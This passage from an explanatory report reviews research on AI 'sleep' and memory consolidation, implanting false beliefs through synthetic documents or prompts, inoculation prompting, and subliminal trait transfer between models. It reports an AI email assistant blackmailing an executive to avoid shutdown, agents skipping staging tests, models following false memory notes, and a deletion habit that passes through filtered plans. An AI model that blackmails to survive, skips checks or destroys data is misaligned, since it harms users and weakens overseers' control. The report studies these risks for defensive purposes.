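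Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision. The dreams themselves need no human supervision, but the reward needs a test with known answers. In the experiment on learning facts, the test and its answers came from SQuAD, a collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

### The benchmark results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the experiments for which Behrouz and colleagues give exact scores. The maths tests used Qwen3-8B and only the transfer phase of sleep, while the other tests used both phases. AIME and HMMT are school maths competitions. GRPO is a common RL method, and OPSD is on-policy distillation from a teacher that sees a worked solution.

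| Test | Before training | Best competing method | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 (SEAL) | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 (SEAL) | 46.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 76.6 (OPSD) | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 68.1 (GRPO) | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.4 | 45.1 (OPSD) | 46.1 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | 0 | 72.5 (SEAL) | 80.0 |

Sleep came first in every comparison, but often by a small margin. The puzzle test had only eight tasks with five dreams each, and Sleep had 32 correct attempts to SEAL's 29. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, Sleep's 2.6-point lead amounts to less than one extra problem solved per attempt, averaged over 16 attempts.

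Most of the gain in learning facts came from dreaming. Without it, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 35.7% for one passage and from 46.2% to 36.2% for 200 passages. Picking experts at random added 0.9 and 1.5 points respectively. In the maths tests, adding new weights raised scores by about one point. Behrouz and colleagues say every component helped, though the model did slightly better on AIME 2025 without the meaning score (69.2 against 69.0).

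A sleep step takes about four times as much compute as a step of ordinary finetuning, but Behrouz and colleagues report that finetuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same maths scores.

The more direct tests of forgetting appear only as graphs. In one, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages it had not seen in training. A model that learned only from its context did much worse after studying both languages than after studying either alone. With three levels of consolidation, the sleep system almost matched its single-language scores. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes the drop as close to zero. A model trained with ordinary finetuning forgot so much of at least one language that its results fell outside the graph. The sleep system also beat several other continual-learning methods at sorting texts into categories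 that were introduced in stages.

In another test, models answer questions that depend on facts hidden in very long texts. The sleep system remained accurate up to 10 million tokens, while Titans, the earlier Google design, declined sharply after about a million. The comparison with larger models is less informative because Behrouz and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, both long superseded, and didn't finetune them. The sleep system was trained on the task and did much worse without that training.

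The evidence for less forgetting is encouraging, especially in translation, where the difference is large. But the published experiments cover only a few stages of learning on chosen tasks, not months of ordinary use. They support a narrower claim than *The sleep framework*, Google Research's October 2026 blog post for a wider audience, which promises a model that continuously takes in new facts.

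### Whether values drift during sleep

Behrouz and colleagues don't report testing refusals, honesty, openness to correction or any other safety behaviour before and after sleep. They also don't report what happens when the material is wrong. A model could do well on all the benchmarks above and still become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

Freezing the old weights only partly protects old behaviour, because the newly trained weights can still affect the output. In the toy model, training only $w_2$ left the old habit intact because ordinary deployments didn't activate $w_2$. If they had, their score would have changed even with $w_1$ frozen. A real model's router can likewise send a familiar request through a new expert. Freezing also covers only part of the model, because the faster blocks' weights still change after each transfer.

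Behrouz and colleagues cite *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), in which Kim and colleagues studied maths models whose teacher had rich extra information. The students could learn to stop expressing uncertainty as they reasoned, and their performance on unfamiliar problems dropped by up to 40%. Behrouz and colleagues argue that storing new knowledge in separate weights before dreaming reduces this risk. Their experiments measure accuracy, though, so they can't show whether a model still expresses uncertainty as often after sleep.

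This matters especially for agents, because willingness to doubt a lesson would lead an instance to rerun the staging tests. The lack of research on this question is not evidence that sleep does harm. The same before-and-after comparisons that Talaei and colleagues ran for instruction following would be an easy way to start finding out.

### Offline passes that affect one session

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use "sleep" for a much shorter-lived change. They want a model to be able to clear its context and still reason about what was in it.

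They use a hybrid model. Some of its layers use ordinary attention, which keeps stored keys and values for every token in the context. Others keep a table of numbers with a fixed size, called *fast weights*. As the model reads token $t$, it updates this table roughly as follows:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_t$ is the table, $k_t$ is a key that works like a label, and $v_t$ is the value to store under it. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old table is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the model writes the new entry. To look up a value, the model multiplies the table by a query $q_t$. The result, $S_tq_t$, is mostly the value whose key resembles the query. If $\alpha_t$ stayed at 0.99, an entry would fade to under 1% of its strength after 500 tokens, so the model has to learn when to keep old entries and when to let them fade.

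When the context is full, the model stops reading new input and makes $N$ passes over the context it already has, updating the fast weights on each pass. Software then clears the stored keys and values, and the model continues. It answers later questions in a single pass, so the extra computation during sleep doesn't delay the answers. These updates use no loss function or gradient, and the model learned how to make them during its original training.

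In one test, the model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, and its context was cleared after each string. It then had to work out what the first digit of each string would be after 32 rounds of a fixed rule. Without extra passes, it got all four right about 10% of the time, barely better than guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four raised it to over 30%.

Extra passes also helped with arithmetic word problems too long for the context. Going from one pass to four raised the accuracy of Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, from 41.9% to 61.5% on problems with six operations and from 21.0% to 27.2% on those with eight. Jet-Nemotron, a 2-billion-parameter model, gained less. In these tests the question came before the long text, so the model could use it to pick out relevant information. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, and Lee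 and colleagues warn that training can become unstable.

Despite their name, fast weights are not shared by every copy of a model. In the algorithm Lee and colleagues published, the table starts at zero for each new sequence. All instances share the trained weights that determine how to fill the table, and sleep leaves those unchanged. So if one instance reads the staging note and consolidates it, the next instance still starts with an empty table and no trace of the note. An engineer could save the table and load it elsewhere, or later train the model on the session's transcript, but either would be a separate step.

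Within the session, the change already has some of the drawbacks of training. After the context is cleared, the instance may keep skipping tests because of numbers in its table, and it can't reread the note or check its date unless software loads the note again. Unlike a change to the shared weights, this one disappears when the session ends.

### Three uses of the same word

Companies also use "sleep" and "dreaming" for processes that only rewrite text. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced its first version of dreaming, a background process in which ChatGPT selects memories from past chats. OpenAI says the older list of saved memories tended to go out of date. Anthropic's dreaming also revises notes. 机器之心 traces part of the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal from the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a model reorganises its context while idle.

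| | Notes | Temporary state | Lasting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Dreaming at Anthropic and OpenAI | Sleep in Lee and colleagues' hybrid models | Google's sleep framework, nightly training of adapters |
| Material for the offline phase | Past sessions and existing notes | The context about to be cleared | Text that a model generates, often from recent material |
| Who carries the change | Instances that load the notes | The instance that slept | Every instance that runs on the new weights |
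| Can people read the result? | Yes, if they have access to the notes | No | No |

A headline about an AI that dreams could refer to any of the three columns, but only the last describes a lasting disposition. That change reaches other instances only when a provider runs them on the updated weights. A provider could keep separate weights for each customer, as Engram does for its client teams.

A company might also combine these categories by letting an agent dream over its notes for a month and then training the model on the cleaned-up file. Only the training run would change the model's weights, because the dreaming would edit only text.

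### Training text that disappears

When a developer trains a model on a constitution or a folder of notes, the source exists as a file before training begins. In Google's system, the model writes much of its training text during sleep. That text can go straight into a weight update, after which neither the system nor its owner needs it, and the context that prompted it may also be gone by then. If the model later skips its staging tests, an engineer may have no original note and no record of the training text that caused this.

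This affects the part of the process that contributed most to learning facts. Deliberately using random experts also makes the source harder to reconstruct, because a dream can contain ideas that were not in the material it started from. Running the model again might produce different dreams, even from the same context.

Developers can avoid this by saving the text as the model generates it. A useful log would link each dream to the context behind it, its score, the test used to reward it and the weights that changed. It would also include rejected dreams, because if a filter discards every dream about a working server, readers can't detect that bias from the dreams that remain. In the experiment with 200 passages, the model used five dreams per passage, or 1,000 in all. If each were a few hundred words long, they would fit in a few megabytes.

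Such a log would help an engineer trace advice about skipping tests to its source, but it would help less with a trait that passes from a teacher model to a student model through text that never mentions it.

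## What a model can reject in its prompt and after training

The safety claim about training on notes assumes that an instance can reject a bad note when it reads it, and that later instances can't reject the same content once it is in their weights. Researchers have tested both assumptions mainly with false facts, because it is usually easy to tell whether a model has accepted one. The results support the second assumption better than the first.

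### Putting a false claim into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models 24 false claims, either in the prompt or through training, and measured how firmly the models held them. The claims were of four kinds, based on how much of a model's existing knowledge contradicted them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
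| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough to rule it out on a closer look |
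| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For the prompted version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. For the trained version, they used synthetic document finetuning (SDF):

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
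2. Have a model list the kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as news articles, papers and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them once.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Finetune an adapter to predict the text of the mixture, one token at a time.

The model was Llama 3.3 70B, and in most experiments each claim had its own adapter. The ordinary pages were meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim required about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, which cost about $80 to generate.

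This is far more text than a line in a memory file. Models typically began to side with the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Variety also mattered. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the claim in related reasoning. Dennis and colleagues trained an adapter on 20 short exchanges per fact and tested only recall, so their adapter may have stored project facts in the shallower way that paraphrases produce.

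### Belief depth

A model may repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured *belief depth*, which covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does known facts.

One of the false claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether models would use the claims in related tasks, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Both prompted and trained models used most of the false claims in such tasks, so these tests alone showed little difference between prompting and training. AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites selected weights directly, mostly failed.

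When challenged, models given the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on it mostly kept to it. In one test, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns.

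One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed, by 52% to 48%, a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. They had defeated it. With the instruction about false finetuning, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The trained model answered that it had passed, "according to verified information". When its debate opponent pointed out supposed contradictions, the trained model explained them away with details from its training documents.

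The trained model doesn't seem to have been just pretending to believe the claims. Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that each claim was true, then put both models in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. The model told to pretend reverted to the true answer much more often than the trained one on subtle claims and on claims about events before the end of its training data.

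Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained false claims into Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable. The model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In the cake example, it noted that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. Future training could change this, but larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

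The internal evidence is less clear. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classed the implanted claims as true in both prompted and trained models, so they would have missed the difference that appeared when the models were challenged.

A stricter test trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers searched for any single direction in the model's activity that separated the false claims from real knowledge. They found one for most claims, but found none for the events after the end of the training data or for three of the five events before it. Even where they found a direction, it may have tracked something other than disbelief, such as the synthetic documents describing things as surprising or unexpected more often than ordinary web pages do.

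### What can still dislodge a trained claim

Egregiously false claims were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures).

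A trained claim is therefore hardest to reject when nothing else in the weights contradicts it, which is true of most notes about a private project. A model can't infer from general knowledge whether a particular company's staging tests are reliable. If the results for public events carry over to private projects, the probes would not be able to tell the staging note apart from real knowledge.

Text in the context can still override a trained claim. Slocum and colleagues gave models a simulated agent session in which a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This lowered the models' belief in the trained claims a lot, and far more than arguing with them or telling them to scrutinise their beliefs did. Similarly, a later instance trained on the staging note could read a status page that shows the server works, and then run the tests.

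But when the same search tool returned a detailed account of the false claim, an untrained model that knew the truth largely accepted the falsehood. So the models were deferring to an authoritative source in their context, with little sign that they weighed it against what they knew. An engineer who knows that a claim is wrong can use this deference by supplying a correction, but it doesn't help an instance that has no reason to look anything up.

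The second assumption therefore needs qualifying. In these experiments, when models had been trained on a plausible claim, they could rarely reject it by thinking about it, but they often dropped it after reading good evidence against it.

### Training a model to accept its prompt

An instance can treat a note as a note, rather than as its own belief, only if it keeps track of where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to stop doing this, so that it would believe any claim placed in a special field of its system prompt. Safety researchers sometimes want to see how a model acts when it holds a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it, and SDF needs a new training run for each set of beliefs.

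Each training example put a claim in this field, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The loss covered only the document. The main version of the training set had about 497,000 documents on 1,025 claims, plus 29,000 chat examples to keep the model behaving normally when the field was empty or irrelevant. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on claims that were not in the training set. Their main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning before it.

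The original model usually mentioned the source. In one test, it went along with the false claim in 30% of responses, but only 8% did so without referring to the prompt. Its belief rate on simple questions about a claim was 0.09, which rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

After training, a Qwen3-8B treated a false statement in its context as a memory. The field contained the statement that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and when the model worked out the company's age, it wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". The statement was still there for the model to read and question.

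Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words that activity makes the model more likely to produce. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words had meanings like "false" or "mistaken". In the original model, the count averaged 0.53 just after a false claim in the field and 0.01 after a true one. In the trained model, it averaged 0.01 after both.

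The training was meant to apply only to the special field, but it also seems to have weakened the model's reaction to false statements in other parts of the prompt. When a false statement appeared in the system prompt without the field around it, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.

Ordinary SDF also made models more likely to judge invented things to be real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average was 0.34 across 25 models that were each trained on documents about a single false claim, and 0.12 for the model trained on many claims. All of the models still recognised real things as real.

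Belief was weaker when a user pushed back, first by asking the model to reconsider and then by saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model trained on claims in the prompt held to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by SDF on one specific claim resisted the pushback even better.

To reduce mentions of the prompt further, the researchers added a round of RL that rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming the prompt as its source. The rate at which the model held to the claim under push-back rose to 55%, and on some tests the belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF. But the reward was nearly the same as the researchers' main measure, and they warn that it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed. After RL, the model more often gave up the claims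 that produced more words for falsehood in the lens, which is some evidence of leftover doubt.

Model size may also matter. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on about 90% of new claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%, so it had mostly learned to follow the field. It may have needed more training claims, or larger models may be better at keeping track of sources.

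Even with these reservations, the results undermine the idea that text in the context is safe because a model can always reject it. To reject a note, a model needs knowledge that contradicts it or a habit of treating it as something somebody wrote. Both come from training, and more training can remove them. A developer might do this by accident, by rewarding an agent for using its notes without saying so, because an agent that keeps writing "according to my notes" is tiresome to use. That reward would resemble the RL stage here, but nobody has tested whether such training makes an agent less critical of its notes.

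The staging note would probably keep its label longer than most. Claims about events after the end of the training data were an exception in every test. The trained models had no knowledge of these events, so they tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found the reverse for claims in the weights, where those about later events were the hardest to tell from real knowledge. The choice between a note and the weights may therefore matter most for facts about a private project.

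### Bad notes that models follow anyway

Models often act on bad notes without any special training. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six recent models acted on false notes in their memory. The rates below apply to sessions in which the software had already placed the note in the model's context.

| | Note relevant to the request | Note not relevant |
|---|---|---|
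| Agent tasks | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Conversations | 42–85% | 0–6% |

The ranges show variation across models. In relevant agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. The models ignored most irrelevant notes, but judging whether a note is relevant is much easier than working out whether a relevant note is true. The staging note is relevant every time an agent deploys something, so the first column applies to it.

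These rates are no lower than the experiments on facts would suggest. A model can reject the claim about the Kansas vote because it has already learned the real result, but it hasn't learned what a user prefers or how a company's server behaves. To reject a claim about those, it would have to check the claim or at least recognize that the note gives no evidence.

A note that every instance follows is little better in practice than a trained habit, except that an engineer can still find and delete it. People's ability to read and correct notes therefore supports the safety claim better than models' tendency to reject them does.

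### Whether a warning label survives training

A developer might try to make doubtful notes safe to train on by starting them with "unverified" or "this turned out to be false", in the hope that the model learns the label along with the claim.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest relevant experiment. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they gave random aliases. Each definition linked an alias to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two random strings. One string marked a reliable source, so if it introduced the definition of xyz, other training examples described xyz as a queen. The other marked an unreliable source, whose definitions never matched the answers in the rest of the data.

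In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions that carried the same two strings. All the new definitions were correct, but the model had no questions and answers from which to learn this. It later answered questions better about people whose definitions carried the reliable string. It had learned in the first stage how much to absorb from each source, although this did not lower its loss in the second.

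This is the best evidence that a label can affect what a model learns, but the effect was small and the data were artificial. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that carried a new string than with those that carried the string marking reliable definitions, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

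In a version without the first stage, the definitions used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" instead of the random strings. The model was better at naming the people in the "is" statements, but no better at answering questions about them, such as which country they lived in.

The model may also lose track of the label after the label has affected what it learns. The researchers trained probes on the model's activity while it answered a question, to identify which string had introduced the alias. The probes failed with the usual word order, in which the string came before the alias, but succeeded when the order was reversed. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, but it suggests that a label can make a model absorb a claim slightly less and the model can still be unable to tell later that the claim was labeled.

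Slocum and colleagues tried more realistic labels and found even less protection. Rewriting their synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. They then began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the model could easily tell from the warning that a document was untrustworthy, but it didn't apply this during training.

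The two studies may disagree because Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on about 2,000 definitions that showed how reliable each label was, while Slocum and colleagues relied on what their model had already learned about which sources are credible.

One kind of label did prevent belief in false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt set out the claims, stated that they were false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. When the prompt was removed after training, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the instruction confined the change to a role-playing part of the model and left its usual truthful behaviour unchanged. The same instruction at the top of a document, outside a conversation, reduced the model's belief in the claims but did not fully prevent it.

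### The same idea applied to behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* uses this kind of instruction to limit what a model learns from flawed examples. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on code that is mostly good but sometimes cheats by passing only the supplied test. In the version described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for code that passes only the supplied test, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

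This can help, perhaps because finetuning on text produces a smaller gradient when the model already gives that text a high probability. A model that skips its tests with probability 0.3 gets a gradient of $-0.7$ from a session in which the agent skips them. If the session opens with an instruction to skip the tests, and the model would then skip them with probability 0.95, the gradient is only $-0.05$, so the weights change less. Wichers and colleagues accordingly recommend choosing the instruction that best elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. Smaller gradients can't fully explain what happens with false claims, though, because the model came to believe most of the claims even when Slocum and colleagues used a longer warning that also summarised them in advance.

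Inoculation hides a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. During training, the system prompt described the assistant as malicious and evil. Afterwards the models behaved well with no system prompt, or with one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behaviour back. "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect.

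Later studies found more leaks of this kind. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews several of them, including one in which statements worded like the training prompt triggered bad behaviour even when they meant the opposite. It also reports that inoculation gives only partial protection when a model learns to cheat during RL. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) traces part of the problem to putting the instruction on every training example, because the model then never sees good behaviour without it. Leaving the instruction off 5% of the examples, all of which showed only the wanted behaviour, substantially reduced the leakage.

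Labeling an agent's note as doubtful within the training text is therefore weak protection against the model learning it. Leaving the note out is safer. Context distillation is another option, because if the teacher reads the warning and ignores the note, the student learns nothing from the note.

### Evidence about goals

Most of this evidence concerns facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test beliefs about values. The nearest equivalent for behaviour comes from Maiya and colleagues, who found that models trained to adopt a character stayed in character more reliably than prompted models when told to drop any role-play.

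In a small experiment, Sutradhar and Roger gave their 27-billion-parameter model a goal and tested it in a scenario where an AI email assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. They stated the goal either as an instruction in the system prompt or as a fact about the assistant in the special field. When the goal was to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns, the model blackmailed the executive in 23 of 60 runs with the instruction and 14 of 60 with the fact, compared with 11 of 60 with no goal. Across four goals, it did so in 42 of 240 runs with instructions and 23 of 240 with facts.

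A model that had learned to accept facts from its prompt did not adopt goals in the same way. It may have accepted that the assistant had such a goal without acting on it, or it may not have believed the statement. Sutradhar and Roger make no claim about belief, because behaviour alone can't distinguish between the two. The experiment stated the goal in the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if training put the goal into the weights.

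If a status page shows the server working, it directly contradicts the staging note's claim that the tests are unreliable, but not its advice to skip them. A model trained on many sessions in which agents skip tests might read the status page, agree that the tests now work, and still deploy without running them.

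## Traits that pass to the student without being written down

A student model can learn traits from its teacher that are not visible in the training text. A developer who checks the text for false claims, bad advice and missing warnings will not find these traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to love owls, and the student came to name owls as its favourite animal.

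### A preference carried by numbers

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt that instructs it to love a certain animal.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and discard any answer in the wrong format.
3. Finetune a student on the requests and answers, without the system prompt.
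4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The size of the effect varies widely between replications. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no preference. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a student on about 30,000 number lists from GPT-4.1, and its rate of answering "owl" rose from about 10% to 25%.

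Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't identify the animal by inspecting the numbers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini look at examples and propose, over many rounds, system prompts that might have produced them. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal.

Part of the signal can come from how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the small model Pythia-160M and its variants, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the order of the numbers seems to matter there.

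### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started as the same model, and they offered a theoretical reason. A simplified version goes like this. Suppose finetuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the shared starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an unrelated request, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

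$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Whatever the subject of the request, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly towards the teacher whenever $\Delta$ has any effect on the outputs the student trains on.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, shows how a student can pick up a trait it wasn't trained on. The model's tendency to write a certain number is $a+b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Finetuning raises the teacher's $a$ to 1, which raises both tendencies by 1. A student trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so its liking for owls also rises to 0.5. In a student whose liking for owls is instead $a-b$, the same training leaves that liking at 0.

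A starting point shared by teacher and student helps traits pass between them but is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of Pythia models on number sequences and counted how often a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
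| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The largest effects between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

On-policy distillation, which several methods for training on notes use, behaves differently. The training text contains only the student's own words, and Tang and colleagues screened it for mentions of the target animal. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct passages produced about 90% of the effect of using 20,000.

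In a version that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, much of this transfer came through the probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss, the transfer dropped sharply within the same model, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

### Context distillation on unrelated requests

The argument about $\Delta$ covers a teacher with changed weights. A teacher that only has a prompt about owls has the same weights as the student, so its influence needs a separate explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student learns to add a similar vector by itself. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the prompt in place,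 the student picked up almost none of the preference.

This also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the student learned a preference more strongly when the vector alone could produce it in an untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor training on the numbers had any effect. A general tendency to rush is probably easier to express as one vector than a staging server's address is, so I expect habits to pass through unrelated text more readily than facts.

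Hu and colleagues point out that this version of the experiment is context distillation, with the same forward-KL loss, on requests unrelated to the text. A note about staging tests might likewise slightly change how the teacher writes a commit message or a list of file names, in ways a reader wouldn't notice.

A student can also pick up the subject of a text without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. The second group still gave crimson a higher probability than the original model did.

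Hu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other system prompt fits the teacher's data as well as the one that produced it, so the hidden prompt can in principle be recovered. Their method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find a set of numbers that works like a prompt. The model then puts it into words, sentence by sentence, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best fit the data. In 18 of 20 runs the recovered prompt named the animal, and one described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

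SALVE often succeeded even when the student had learned nothing. Two Llama models barely changed after training on number lists, although the lists contained enough information to identify the animal. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, the Llama students also picked up the preference. A model that seems immune may therefore become susceptible after a small change to the training setup.

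Findings about other conditions are less consistent. Blank and colleagues saw the effect with adapters but not when they finetuned all the weights, and it was much weaker in a Gemma model than in Qwen. Tang and colleagues found it with full finetuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Training on notes usually uses adapters, so doubt about whether the effect occurs with full finetuning does little to reduce the risk here.

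### A habit of deleting, learned from records without deletions

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit could pass between agents the way a harmless taste for owls can. They finetuned a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right action. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers used a filter to remove every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "remove" and "clean", then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

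In a test of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student could either delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving. It chose deletion first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

The teacher's habit accounts for only part of that increase. One control student, whose teacher was trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions, chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials. Another, whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks, did so in 16.4%. Dang and colleagues think the training made students commit immediately to a single action, which was sometimes destructive.

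The controls looked much safer in a second test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The table shows how often each model's first substantive action was destructive, and how often an episode ended with something irreversibly destroyed.

| | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
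| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Dang and colleagues then had another language model check the filtered plans for any sign of destruction. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, which contained a call to a tool named `purge_records()` that the filter had missed. Students trained on the remaining plans chose destruction in 41.8% of trials, so the extra check didn't help.

A typical surviving plan was to use the report tool to record the results of a load test. In these plans, the deleting teacher chose tools that were, if anything, less drastic than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied only the visible actions should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues couldn't locate the signal. One possible source is the filter, which discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the choice of tasks that survived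 may itself have carried information. A reader who approves plans one at a time can't see this. However, the effect also appeared in larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

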